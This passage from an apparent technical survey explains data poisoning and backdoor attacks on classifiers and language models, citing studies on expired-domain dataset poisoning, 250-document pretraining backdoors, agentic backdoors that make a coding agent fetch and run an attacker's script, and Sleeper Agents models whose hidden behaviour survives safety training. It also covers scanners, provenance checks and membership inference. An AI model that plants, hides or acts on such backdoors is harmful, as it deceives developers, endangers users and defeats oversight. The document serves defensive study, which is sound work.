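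∂A/∂D′ = (∂A/∂w) · (∂w*/∂D′)

and the last factor describes how the finished parameters would respond to a small change in a training example. Calculating it exactly involves inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a network with a million parameters, that matrix has 10¹² entries.

The attacker also has to act first, often without knowing D or the training settings, and the developer can then clean the data or choose another training method.

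### Degrading the whole model

The last factor is manageable for support vector machines, which were among the leading classifiers before deep networks. They draw the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, and only the examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect its position. If one of these examples moves slightly, the boundary shifts smoothly, as long as the same examples remain influential.

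In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) designed a single poisoned example. They copied an example from one class, gave it the label of the other, and moved it a small step in the direction that most increased the loss on a separate set of 500 examples. They recomputed the boundary after each step and continued until the loss stopped rising. The loss has many local maxima, so this search may not find the best point, but it found good ones on an artificial two-dimensional problem.

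"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" tests an attack that adds a mislabelled point to the training data and alters it to increase the classifier's error. One set of tests used pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training examples. In the runs shown, one added point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than flipping a label alone did. The attack also made a 7 labelled as a 1 look slightly like a 1.

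These figures don't carry over to larger systems. One point in 100 has far more influence than one in a million, the attacker knew all the training data, and the damage varied a lot between random training sets. But the experiment shows that a designed example can do much more damage than a random mistake, the kind of error developers usually expect in their data.

### Chosen inputs and correct labels

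A developer who tests a model before release will notice an error rate of 15%, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden can target a single input and leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

*Gradient matching* does this without solving the inner problem. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify one photograph of a bird as a frog. A training step on that photograph with the label "frog" would move the parameters in a certain direction. The attacker slightly alters real photographs of frogs until a training step on them moves the parameters in nearly the same direction. When the developer trains the model on the altered photographs, it learns to classify the bird as a frog.

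Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested this attack on CIFAR-10 by altering 500 of its 50,000 training pictures. When the change to each pixel was limited to 8, 16 and 22 out of 255, the trained network gave the target the attacker's label in 75%, 95% and 100% of 20 trials. The network still classified about 95% of the standard test pictures correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

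Gradient matching is also a *clean-label* attack, since the altered pictures of frogs still have the label "frog". The attacker needs no control over the labels, and anyone who checks them will find no mistakes. *Bullseye polytope* is a clean-label attack on developers who fine-tune a network that someone else has pretrained. The attacker, who knows the pretrained network, alters pictures from one class until their internal representations surround that of the target. A classifier trained on these pictures with their correct label will usually give the target that label too.

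In Han and colleagues' tests, bullseye polytope succeeded in 95–100% of trials on CIFAR-10. An older clean-label attack, designed to move the poisoned pictures onto the target instead of around it, succeeded in 15–35%. On a dataset with 200 classes, bullseye polytope succeeded in only 30%.

Checking training images by eye is a poor defence against poisoning. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had been altered but correctly labelled.

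### Buying a share of a dataset

All these experiments start with poisoned data already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined how an outsider could put it there.

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because distributing the pictures themselves would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Everyone who trains on such a dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses. After the list is published, some of the domain names expire, and whoever buys one can put different pictures at the same addresses.

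In 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked which expired domains in ten datasets were for sale. They estimate that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of each dataset, with larger shares in older datasets because more of their domains had expired. In a talk on the work, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini reports buying such domains and gaining control of 0.01% of the data.

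Some attacks require suitable captions as well as control of the pictures. Earlier experiments had shown that poisoning 0.01% of a dataset could work, but in those experiments the attacker also wrote the captions. Someone who buys an expired domain can't change the captions, so they have to look for domains whose pictures already have suitable ones.

Other datasets contain copies of the text itself, made at regular intervals. Editors remove most vandalism from Wikipedia within minutes, but Carlini and colleagues found that the official process copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore make a malicious edit just before an article was copied, and the edit would stay in the copy after editors removed it from the site.

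In 2023 the team knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, but some people are now openly attempting one. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a campaign that began in January 2026 and asks website owners to feed faulty code to AI companies' crawlers. It was unclear how many would join or how easily the companies could filter out the code.

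### Propaganda in the comments

An attacker can also write on pages that belong to other people. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a language model's pretraining data. They multiplied three probabilities:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Common Crawl, a public web archive, supplies much of the pretraining data for open models. In a sample of about 182,000 of its pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments that researchers inserted into copies of such pages. An open set of filters for language, quality and other properties then let through 5.5% of the pages. Multiplying these rates suggests that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, which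 other researchers have found is enough for a backdoor.

This is probably an overestimate. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, for good ethical reasons, so they couldn't observe how many comments a moderator or spam filter would delete. They also assumed the attacker could post on every page with comments. In a separate count, they found that fewer than a quarter of such pages accepted comments from people without an account. That would cut the success rate to about 0.03% for an attacker who doesn't register. Buying advertisements would not work, since more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages contained no text advertisements.

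To measure how such comments affect a model, the researchers pretrained models on text that included short exchanges praising one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They tested how often a model assigned a higher probability to the answer that favoured the promoted company, using 20 new questions for each of three pairs of companies. They then fine-tuned the models on unpoisoned chat and safety examples and repeated the test. The table shows the change compared with a clean model of the same size, when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

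| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

Models of every size picked up about the same bias in pretraining, but the larger ones lost more of it in fine-tuning. That is mildly reassuring, though the largest model tested is roughly a thousandth the size of the largest language models. The test also had so few questions that a remaining shift of two or three points may be chance.

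A poison rate of 0.1% is also far more than comments could supply. An attacker who tried to comment on every page in the archive would reach only 0.13% of the documents, and a comment of about 40 words is a small part of most pages. At a more realistic 0.001% of tokens, larger models were more easily influenced. Pretraining shifted the smallest model by 3.0 points and the largest by 11.2. Fine-tuning reduced the largest model's shift to 2.3 points, almost the same as with a hundred times more poison.

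### How damage grows with the amount of poison

Poison can also make a language model worse at predicting text in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely ones. They recorded the relative increase

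Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of a clean model) − 1

with both models tested on clean text. The two models had the same design, amount of training and schedule. The poison consisted of chat exchanges whose answers were random characters or, in another series of runs, French translations of English documents. Across models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the results approximately fitted a power law,

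Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

where ε now stands for the share of poisoned tokens, not for a perturbation budget.

The exponent a determines how much perplexity rises at poison rates where the increase is too small to measure. Suppose 1% poison raises perplexity by 5%. If a = 2, reducing the poison to 0.01% makes the increase 10,000 times smaller, or 0.0005%. If a = 1, the increase is only 100 times smaller, or 0.05%.

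Smooth theory predicts a = 2. Take a model with one parameter w, a clean loss of w² and a poison loss of (w − 1)². Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − ε)w² + ε(w − 1)²

which is lowest at w = ε. The clean loss at that point is ε². The same thing happens with many parameters: poison moves the optimum by a distance proportional to ε, but the clean loss is flat at its own minimum, so it rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove that a fractional exponent is impossible if the losses are smooth enough to be written as power series, the clean loss has a well-defined minimum, and the poisoned model sits at the nearby optimum of the mixture.

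The measured exponents are not whole numbers. They start near 1, then fall during training in the smaller models and rise in the larger ones. A value of 1 is easy to explain because real training stops before it reaches the minimum. The loss still has a slope where training stops, so a small movement changes the loss in proportion to the distance moved.

For fractional values, Halder and colleagues propose that training learns some directions in the space of parameters much more slowly than others. Longer training reduces the remaining error in the slow directions, but it also gives the poison more time to pull on parameters that clean data barely constrains. Suppose that after training time T the remaining clean error is proportional to T^(−β) and the pull of the poison to εT^γ. The two are equal when T is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and the damage at that time is proportional to

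ε^(2β/(β+γ))

With β = 2 and γ = 1, for example, the exponent is 4/3.

The power law is better supported than this explanation of it. The mathematics is exact for a simplified regression model, and simulations of that model agree, but applying it to language models requires assuming that training happens to stop near the balance point. The sum of a linear and a quadratic term can also look like a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2 over a narrow range of poison rates, but it could not produce the exponents below 1 seen in the smaller models.

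The regression model suggests that poison is most dangerous where clean data is scarce. In one case, the exponent relating damage to the amount of poison is 1 if clean examples of every feature are plentiful, but 0.5 if each feature has only a few, because there is then little clean data to outweigh a poisoned example. Removing 99% of the poison would reduce the damage a hundredfold if clean examples are plentiful, but only tenfold if they are scarce.

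### Cleaning the data and limiting its influence

The threshold classifier from the start of this section is easy to defend. The developer can discard every point more than 10 away from the middle of its class, which removes the attacker's ten points at 50. An attacker who knows the rule can put them at 10 instead, but this moves the threshold only to 5.45, and the error rate on the second class is 1.2% instead of 8.6%.

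Robust training keeps the suspicious points but reduces their influence. If a developer used medians instead of means, all ten points at 50 could stay in the data and the threshold would move only to about 5.13.

Both defences work because the poison lies far from the clean data, but clean-label poison does not stand out in this way. Han and colleagues compared several defences on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned pictures and a budget of 16 out of 255. *Deep k-NN* removes pictures whose label differs from that of the most similar pictures. *Meta-Sift* ranks pictures by how suspicious they are, and here it discarded the top 1,000. *EPIC*, a robust training method, drops examples whose gradients are unlike those of other examples. *SAGE*, the researchers' own filter, compares every picture with 20 that an expert has confirmed as clean and two confirmed as poisoned.

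| Defence | Bullseye polytope, success | Gradient matching, success | Pictures removed (gradient matching) | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE | 0% | 5% | 897 | 480 |
| Deep k-NN | 0% | 10% | 225 | 39 |
| Meta-Sift | 35% | 40% | 1,000 | 51 |
| EPIC | 15% | 5% | 20,174 | 60 |

The defenses' results against gradient matching look better than they should. EPIC discarded 40% of the training set but only 12% of the poison, less than random deletion would have removed, yet the attack almost always failed. Deep k-NN removed fewer than 0.5% of the pictures, which can hardly explain why the network's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.1%. Something else probably differed between the defended and undefended training runs, and it may have weakened the attack by itself.

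SAGE found nearly all the poison, but it needs two confirmed examples from the same attack, which a developer who hasn't noticed the attack won't have. The attacks in these tests were also not designed to evade it.

Filters for text have done badly in recent tests. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge on 5,040 clean examples mixed with 100 poisoned ones, which were meant to make a model leak proprietary data. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed most of them. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages to improve their quality, which may also remove poison. When Graf and colleagues tried this, garbled text survived in about 1% of documents, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65%.

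Even a fully informed filter can't remove some kinds of poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained models on ordinary requests paired with short answers from a model that had been given a hidden preference, for instance for the United Kingdom. The answers contained no visible praise of the country, but models trained on them began to name it as a favourite. None of 11 defences applied to the data reliably prevented this. In one defence, another model rewrote every answer. In another, a filter was given the target and an exact description of the attack. The researchers also trained a classifier on known samples to tell clean answers and four kinds of poison apart. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

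This attack requires much more access than an attacker gets by buying a few domains. The main tests used datasets in which every answer was poisoned, and the effect depended on the share of poisoned answers, not their number. Poisoning 2,000 answers out of 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. The danger is therefore greatest for a developer who buys or downloads a complete fine-tuning dataset from someone else. The results also varied widely between models. When the target was Ronald Reagan, one model named him in 96% of its answers and another in 6%. Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing the trained model as well, which sometimes revealed the attack.

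Provenance checks examine where data came from rather than its content. To stop attacks through expired domains, Carlini and colleagues proposed that datasets include each picture's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does. Six of the ten datasets adopted this. The check also rejects pictures that a website has harmlessly resized or recompressed, so the dataset loses some clean data. For Wikipedia, they proposed copying articles in random order, or delaying the copy until editors have had time to undo malicious changes.

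A hash can't detect poison that was already on the page when the maintainers compiled the list, and poisoned comments may well have been there by then. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting the text, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, but they have not tested either measure. Removing all comments would prevent poisoning through comments, but it would also discard useful ones and do nothing about poison in the articles themselves.

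## Backdoors planted in training and triggered at inference

In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches a model to react to a trigger, such as a sticker or a phrase, and can later add the trigger to any input. This makes a backdoor more flexible than poisoning a model to misclassify one photograph, which the attacker has to choose before training.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea to Geigel, who in 2013 hid a malicious payload in a neural network's weights and activated it with a trigger sequence. The best-known early example is *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg poisoned a road sign classifier by adding pictures of stop signs with a small sticker to its training data and labelling them as speed limit signs. The trained classifier still recognised ordinary stop signs, but it took most stop signs with the sticker for speed limit signs. Gu and colleagues could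 use a plain sticker because their training data had created the weakness, whereas researchers who attack a finished classifier with stickers have to compute a pattern that exploits a weakness it already has.

### Two aims in one loss

Let T(x) be the input x with the trigger added, and t the output that the attacker wants. The attacker is looking for parameters w that make this sum small:

E[ℓ(f(x; w), y)] + λ·E[ℓ(f(T(x); w), t)]

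The first term is small when the model answers normally on inputs without the trigger, and the second is small when it gives the attacker's chosen answer on inputs with the trigger. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. An attacker who only supplies data doesn't have to minimize this objective, because the developer's training does it. If a share s of the training examples carries the trigger, the ordinary training loss is (1 − s) times the first term plus s times the second, which is the same objective with λ = s/(1 − s), up to a constant factor.

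The second term matters even when s, and therefore λ, is tiny, because the two terms concern different inputs and so hardly compete. Suppose a spam filter adds up word weights and converts the total into a probability of spam, and typical spam has a total of 3, which converts to 95%. The attacker adds copies of such spam to the training set, labeled "legitimate" and each containing the same made-up word, which occurs nowhere else. Each copy lowers the weight of that word by the step size times the filter's current probability of spam. With a step size of 0.1, about 40 copies bring the weight to −3, so adding the word to typical spam lowers it to the threshold. Clean messages don't contain the word, so they contribute nothing to the gradient for its weight. If the filter takes one training step per message and the clean mail keeps the other weights in place, 40 copies are enough whether there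 are ten thousand clean messages or ten million.

A neural network has no separate weight for each word, so clean examples also affect the parts that respond to the trigger, though only experiments can show how much.

According to NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on predictive systems, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. A company hired to train the model can also plant a backdoor through the training code.

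### 250 documents

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. At that share, poisoning a model trained on a trillion tokens takes a billion poisoned tokens, so large models looked hard to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share matters.

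The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave each size about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that an earlier study had found made the best use of a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. For each of these eight combinations of size and data, they trained separate versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data, and they ran each version three times.

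A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the association would write gibberish after the trigger. To measure this, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly damaged.

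| Parameters | Training tokens, about | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The largest model saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest but was no better protected.

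By contrast, the general damage that Halder and colleagues measured and the hidden preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted both grew with the share of poisoned examples in the training data. Neither attack used a trigger. This probably explains the difference, because without a trigger, clean examples with the same kinds of input counteract the poisoned ones.

Souly and colleagues also tried a less destructive behaviour. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many were in the same batch. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned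 examples to learn the behaviour. The same is true of the spam filter, because each step changes the weight by only a limited amount.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger, using between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. For the attack success rate, here the share of triggered harmful requests that the model answered, they fitted the formula

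ASR ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. To reach 80%, the formula requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly they grow. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public service, to switch languages. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, again with datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

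Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had distributed the poisoned data. In Llama, when all the poisoned data came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate almost to zero. The team also imitated safety training by fine-tuning the language-switching models on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and longer training of this kind nearly removed the backdoor from Pythia. This test was easy for the defender because the examples targeted the same behaviour that the attacker had planted.

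The study tested only simple behaviours, and its largest model is about a hundredth the size of the largest in use. It did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the full course of later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that writing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, so the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

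### More data and harder behaviours

*Gaperon* (2025) planted harmless backdoors in the pretraining data of a family of French and English models so that others could study the backdoors. The models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, far more than in Souly and colleagues' study. One trigger switches the output from English to French and another to German. The smallest model switched in about 90% of 1,000 test documents, and the two larger ones in 98% to 99%. Models can therefore learn backdoors even when they train on trillions of tokens of clean text. But each trigger had 25,600 poisoned examples, about a hundred times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed, so the experiment can't show whether 250 would have been enough.

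Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to implant a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that write computer commands. The trigger is meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change the script at any time without modifying the model again.

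One trigger was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company. The company's employees would type such paths anyway, so the attacker needs no control over the input at inference. This second trigger is an exception to NIST's requirement, written for predictive systems, that the attacker control both the training data and the input at inference.

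The table gives the results at the end of all training, averaged over three runs. In the first two columns of results, an attack counts as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.

| Parameters | Rare string, 32 attempts | File path, 32 attempts | File path, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
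| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

Models of all three sizes trained on the same amounts of clean and poisoned text, so the larger models seem to have been more vulnerable because of their size. But individual runs varied widely. With the file path trigger, the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24% to 84%.

The form of the poison mattered more than the size of the model. The figures above come from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer saying that the trigger calls for the command. Hu and colleagues also tried invented conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, and the largest model's success rate for file paths was then only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations in later training overwrite a learned response more easily than a learned fact, but they did not test this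 explanation. The result is a problem for developers who hope to filter out poison by its format, because the prose version looks like ordinary documentation.

This attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents. Planting that many would take nearly 400 million attempts at the success rate Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely at every model size. With 2,500, a 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the behaviour they want to plant.

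It is unclear whether that number stays constant for this behaviour as models and datasets grow. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate was 20.8% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.8% for one with 4 billion, which had trained on more clean text. Each rate comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the main experiment differed by almost as much as these two rates do.

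### Persistence through safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) gave strong reason to doubt that safety training removes backdoors nobody knows about. The researchers fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to behave well until a trigger appeared. One kind of model wrote either secure code or code with vulnerabilities, depending on the year given in the prompt.

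*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) recounts that the backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. They were most persistent in larger models and in models that had learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well when testers used imitations of the trigger. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves during fine-tuning, with no limit on how much data they used, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could plant one.

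Later results are mixed on whether backdoors survive further training. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, who poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. Backdoors that produced gibberish survived later training, but most of those that made the model answer harmful requests did not. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo in which backdoors with short triggers almost stopped working after one round of renewed safety training, while those with longer triggers still worked after several rounds.

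Whether a backdoor survives safety training also depends on how the attacker plants it. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) tested an attack on a one-billion-parameter model during fine-tuning. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of unsafe prompts after safety training when the attacker added it gradually, but safety training erased it when the attacker added it all at once at the beginning.

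Hu and colleagues found almost no decline. Their largest model's success rate for file paths, with 32 attempts, was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. They cite the 250-document study by Souly and colleagues as further evidence that pretraining backdoors survive such training, but that study did not show this, and its small test suggested the opposite.

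In the spam filter, clean mail never changes the weight of the made-up word, so the backdoor would last forever. In a neural network, later training should remove a backdoor only to the extent that it changes the parts the trigger depends on, which might reconcile these results. Training a model to refuse harmful requests directly opposes a backdoor that makes it answer them, but training it to use a command line may not change a false belief about one kind of file path. The survey's account of short triggers supports this explanation. According to that account, when the trigger is short, the model's internal activity still mostly reflects the harmful request, so safety training on similar requests overwrites the backdoor.

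### Testing and scanning for backdoors

Ordinary evaluation measures the first term of the attacker's objective, which the attacker also wants to keep small. In Hu and colleagues' study, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. After the later training, none of the poisoned models' answers to a standard set of command-line requests contained the malicious command.

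Searching at random for a trigger that is an arbitrary string is impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token sequences. A tester who came close would also usually not know it. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases resembling the real trigger, the fine-tuned models mostly behaved normally.

Someone who has the model's parameters can look for other signs of a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner they built for Microsoft. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce text from its training data. It then picks out likely triggers from that text by looking for the unusual output probabilities and attention patterns (how strongly each token draws on earlier ones) that appear when a trigger is present.

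In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the false alarm rate is low, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would clear all 13 about 5% of the time.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) points out that triggers remain difficult to detect when they vary from one input to the next or are a general feature of the text. The file paths may be a trigger of this kind, since the models reacted just as often to paths that never appeared in the poisoned data. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) can narrow the search for a trigger. On a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent, it found phrases related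 in meaning to the trigger, but none of them set off the hidden behaviour, so they could not confirm what the model does.

Researchers who can detect a trigger's effect inside a model may still be unable to stop it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language-switching backdoors in models with one and eight billion parameters. Some internal features reliably indicated that a trigger was present, but suppressing them rarely prevented the switch. Suppressing certain features in the residual stream, the running signal that each layer reads and adds to, did prevent it.

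*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the triggers in the Gaperon models activate many of the same components that the models normally use to represent the output language. Removing those components would therefore probably also damage the models' ordinary French or German.

Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. The check does not require knowing the trigger, because the agent eventually has to issue the malicious command. It offers less protection against a backdoor that makes the model produce harmful text, such as a program with a subtle flaw.

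### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Scanners rely on traces that particular ways of planting a backdoor leave behind. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor without leaving any trace that an efficient test could find.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it.

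Their first construction works for any classifier h and uses digital signatures. A signature σ is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a message m, but that anyone can check. The company treats most of the application as m and a few unimportant digits as σ, and delivers

h̃(m, σ) = the company's chosen answer if σ is a valid signature of m, and h(m, σ) otherwise

The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which h̃ and h differ. This is infeasible if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The guarantee applies when the bank can only query the classifier. If the bank can read the code, it might notice the signature check.

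The second construction withstands even an inspector who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of the form

h(x) = sign of [w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘcos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))]

An honest trainer draws the vectors g₁ to gₘ at random, leaves them fixed and trains only the weights w. A malicious trainer instead draws them so that, for a small secret vector k, every product gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the classifier's answer.

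Anyone who could efficiently tell these vectors from untampered ones could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard, and much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on their difficulty. The company could still prove that it had used the bank's data and the agreed algorithm, because it tampered only with the random numbers.

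This also makes robustness harder to certify. Even if an honest training method always produces classifiers without adversarial examples, a malicious trainer could produce one that looks the same but has an adversarial example near every input. The theorem rules out any efficient test that approves the honest classifiers and rejects the backdoored ones, because such a test would detect the backdoor.

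The theorem is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. The second construction covers shallow networks whose first layer stays random, whereas developers normally train every layer. It is not known whether the backdoor would survive that training. The proof also assumes the attacker controls the training process. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data are probably detectable, because existing statistical tests find traces of them.

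Their second construction also gives the company less power than it appears to. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can get the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides.

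Bogdanov and colleagues extended the result to deep networks with a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers within a limited range. Unlike the earlier backdoor, theirs gives the trainer pairs of distinct inputs that the network maps to almost the same output. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell such a network from an honestly trained one, because such pairs exist for honestly trained networks too. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, only the malicious trainer can produce these pairs efficiently.

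Retraining a classifier may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rewrite any neural network, using one extra layer, so that it gives the same outputs but its gradient is zero for every loss function. The new network stores its weights redundantly, so changing any single weight doesn't affect the output, and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged. A user who noticed that retraining had changed nothing would have reason to be suspicious.

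The bank can take some precautions without having to detect a backdoor. It could supply the random numbers for training itself and demand a cryptographic proof that the company used them, although such proofs take a lot of computation and don't help if the company also designs the training method. It could also add random noise to several copies of each application and average the classifier's answers. This neutralises a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the change the backdoor needs. However, more noise makes the classifier less accurate, and a company that knows the noise level in advance can build a backdoor that uses a larger change.

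## Queries that reveal training data

A model can leak information about its training data even if no one has tampered with either. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so the model usually has a lower loss on them than on similar examples it has never seen. An attacker seeking private information can look for this difference at inference.

### Was this record in the training set?

*Membership inference* is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

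The simplest attack computes the model's loss on the record and labels the record a member of the training set if the loss is below a threshold. This works badly because records differ in difficulty. A model may have a low loss on a clear photograph of a horse that it never trained on and a high loss on a strange one that it did train on.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore estimated what the loss on each record would be with and without training on it. Their likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) has four steps:

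1. Train many models like the target on random samples of similar data, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. Take each model's confidence p in the record's correct label. The loss is −log p, so the two carry the same information. Convert p to φ = log(p / (1 − p)), whose values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models trained with the record, and another to the values from models trained without it.
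4. Compute φ for the target model, and divide the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve. Answer "member" if this likelihood ratio is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the target is 98% confident about two photographs, so φ is 3.89 for both. The first photograph is unusual, and φ averages 4 in models trained with it and 2 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The likelihood ratio is about 6, which is evidence that the target was trained on it. The second photograph is easy, and the averages are 4 and 3.9. The ratio is about 1, so the attacker learns almost nothing, even though the target's loss is the same for both photographs.

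Carlini and colleagues mostly used 256 extra models. They put each record in half of the models' training sets, so they could use the same models for every record.

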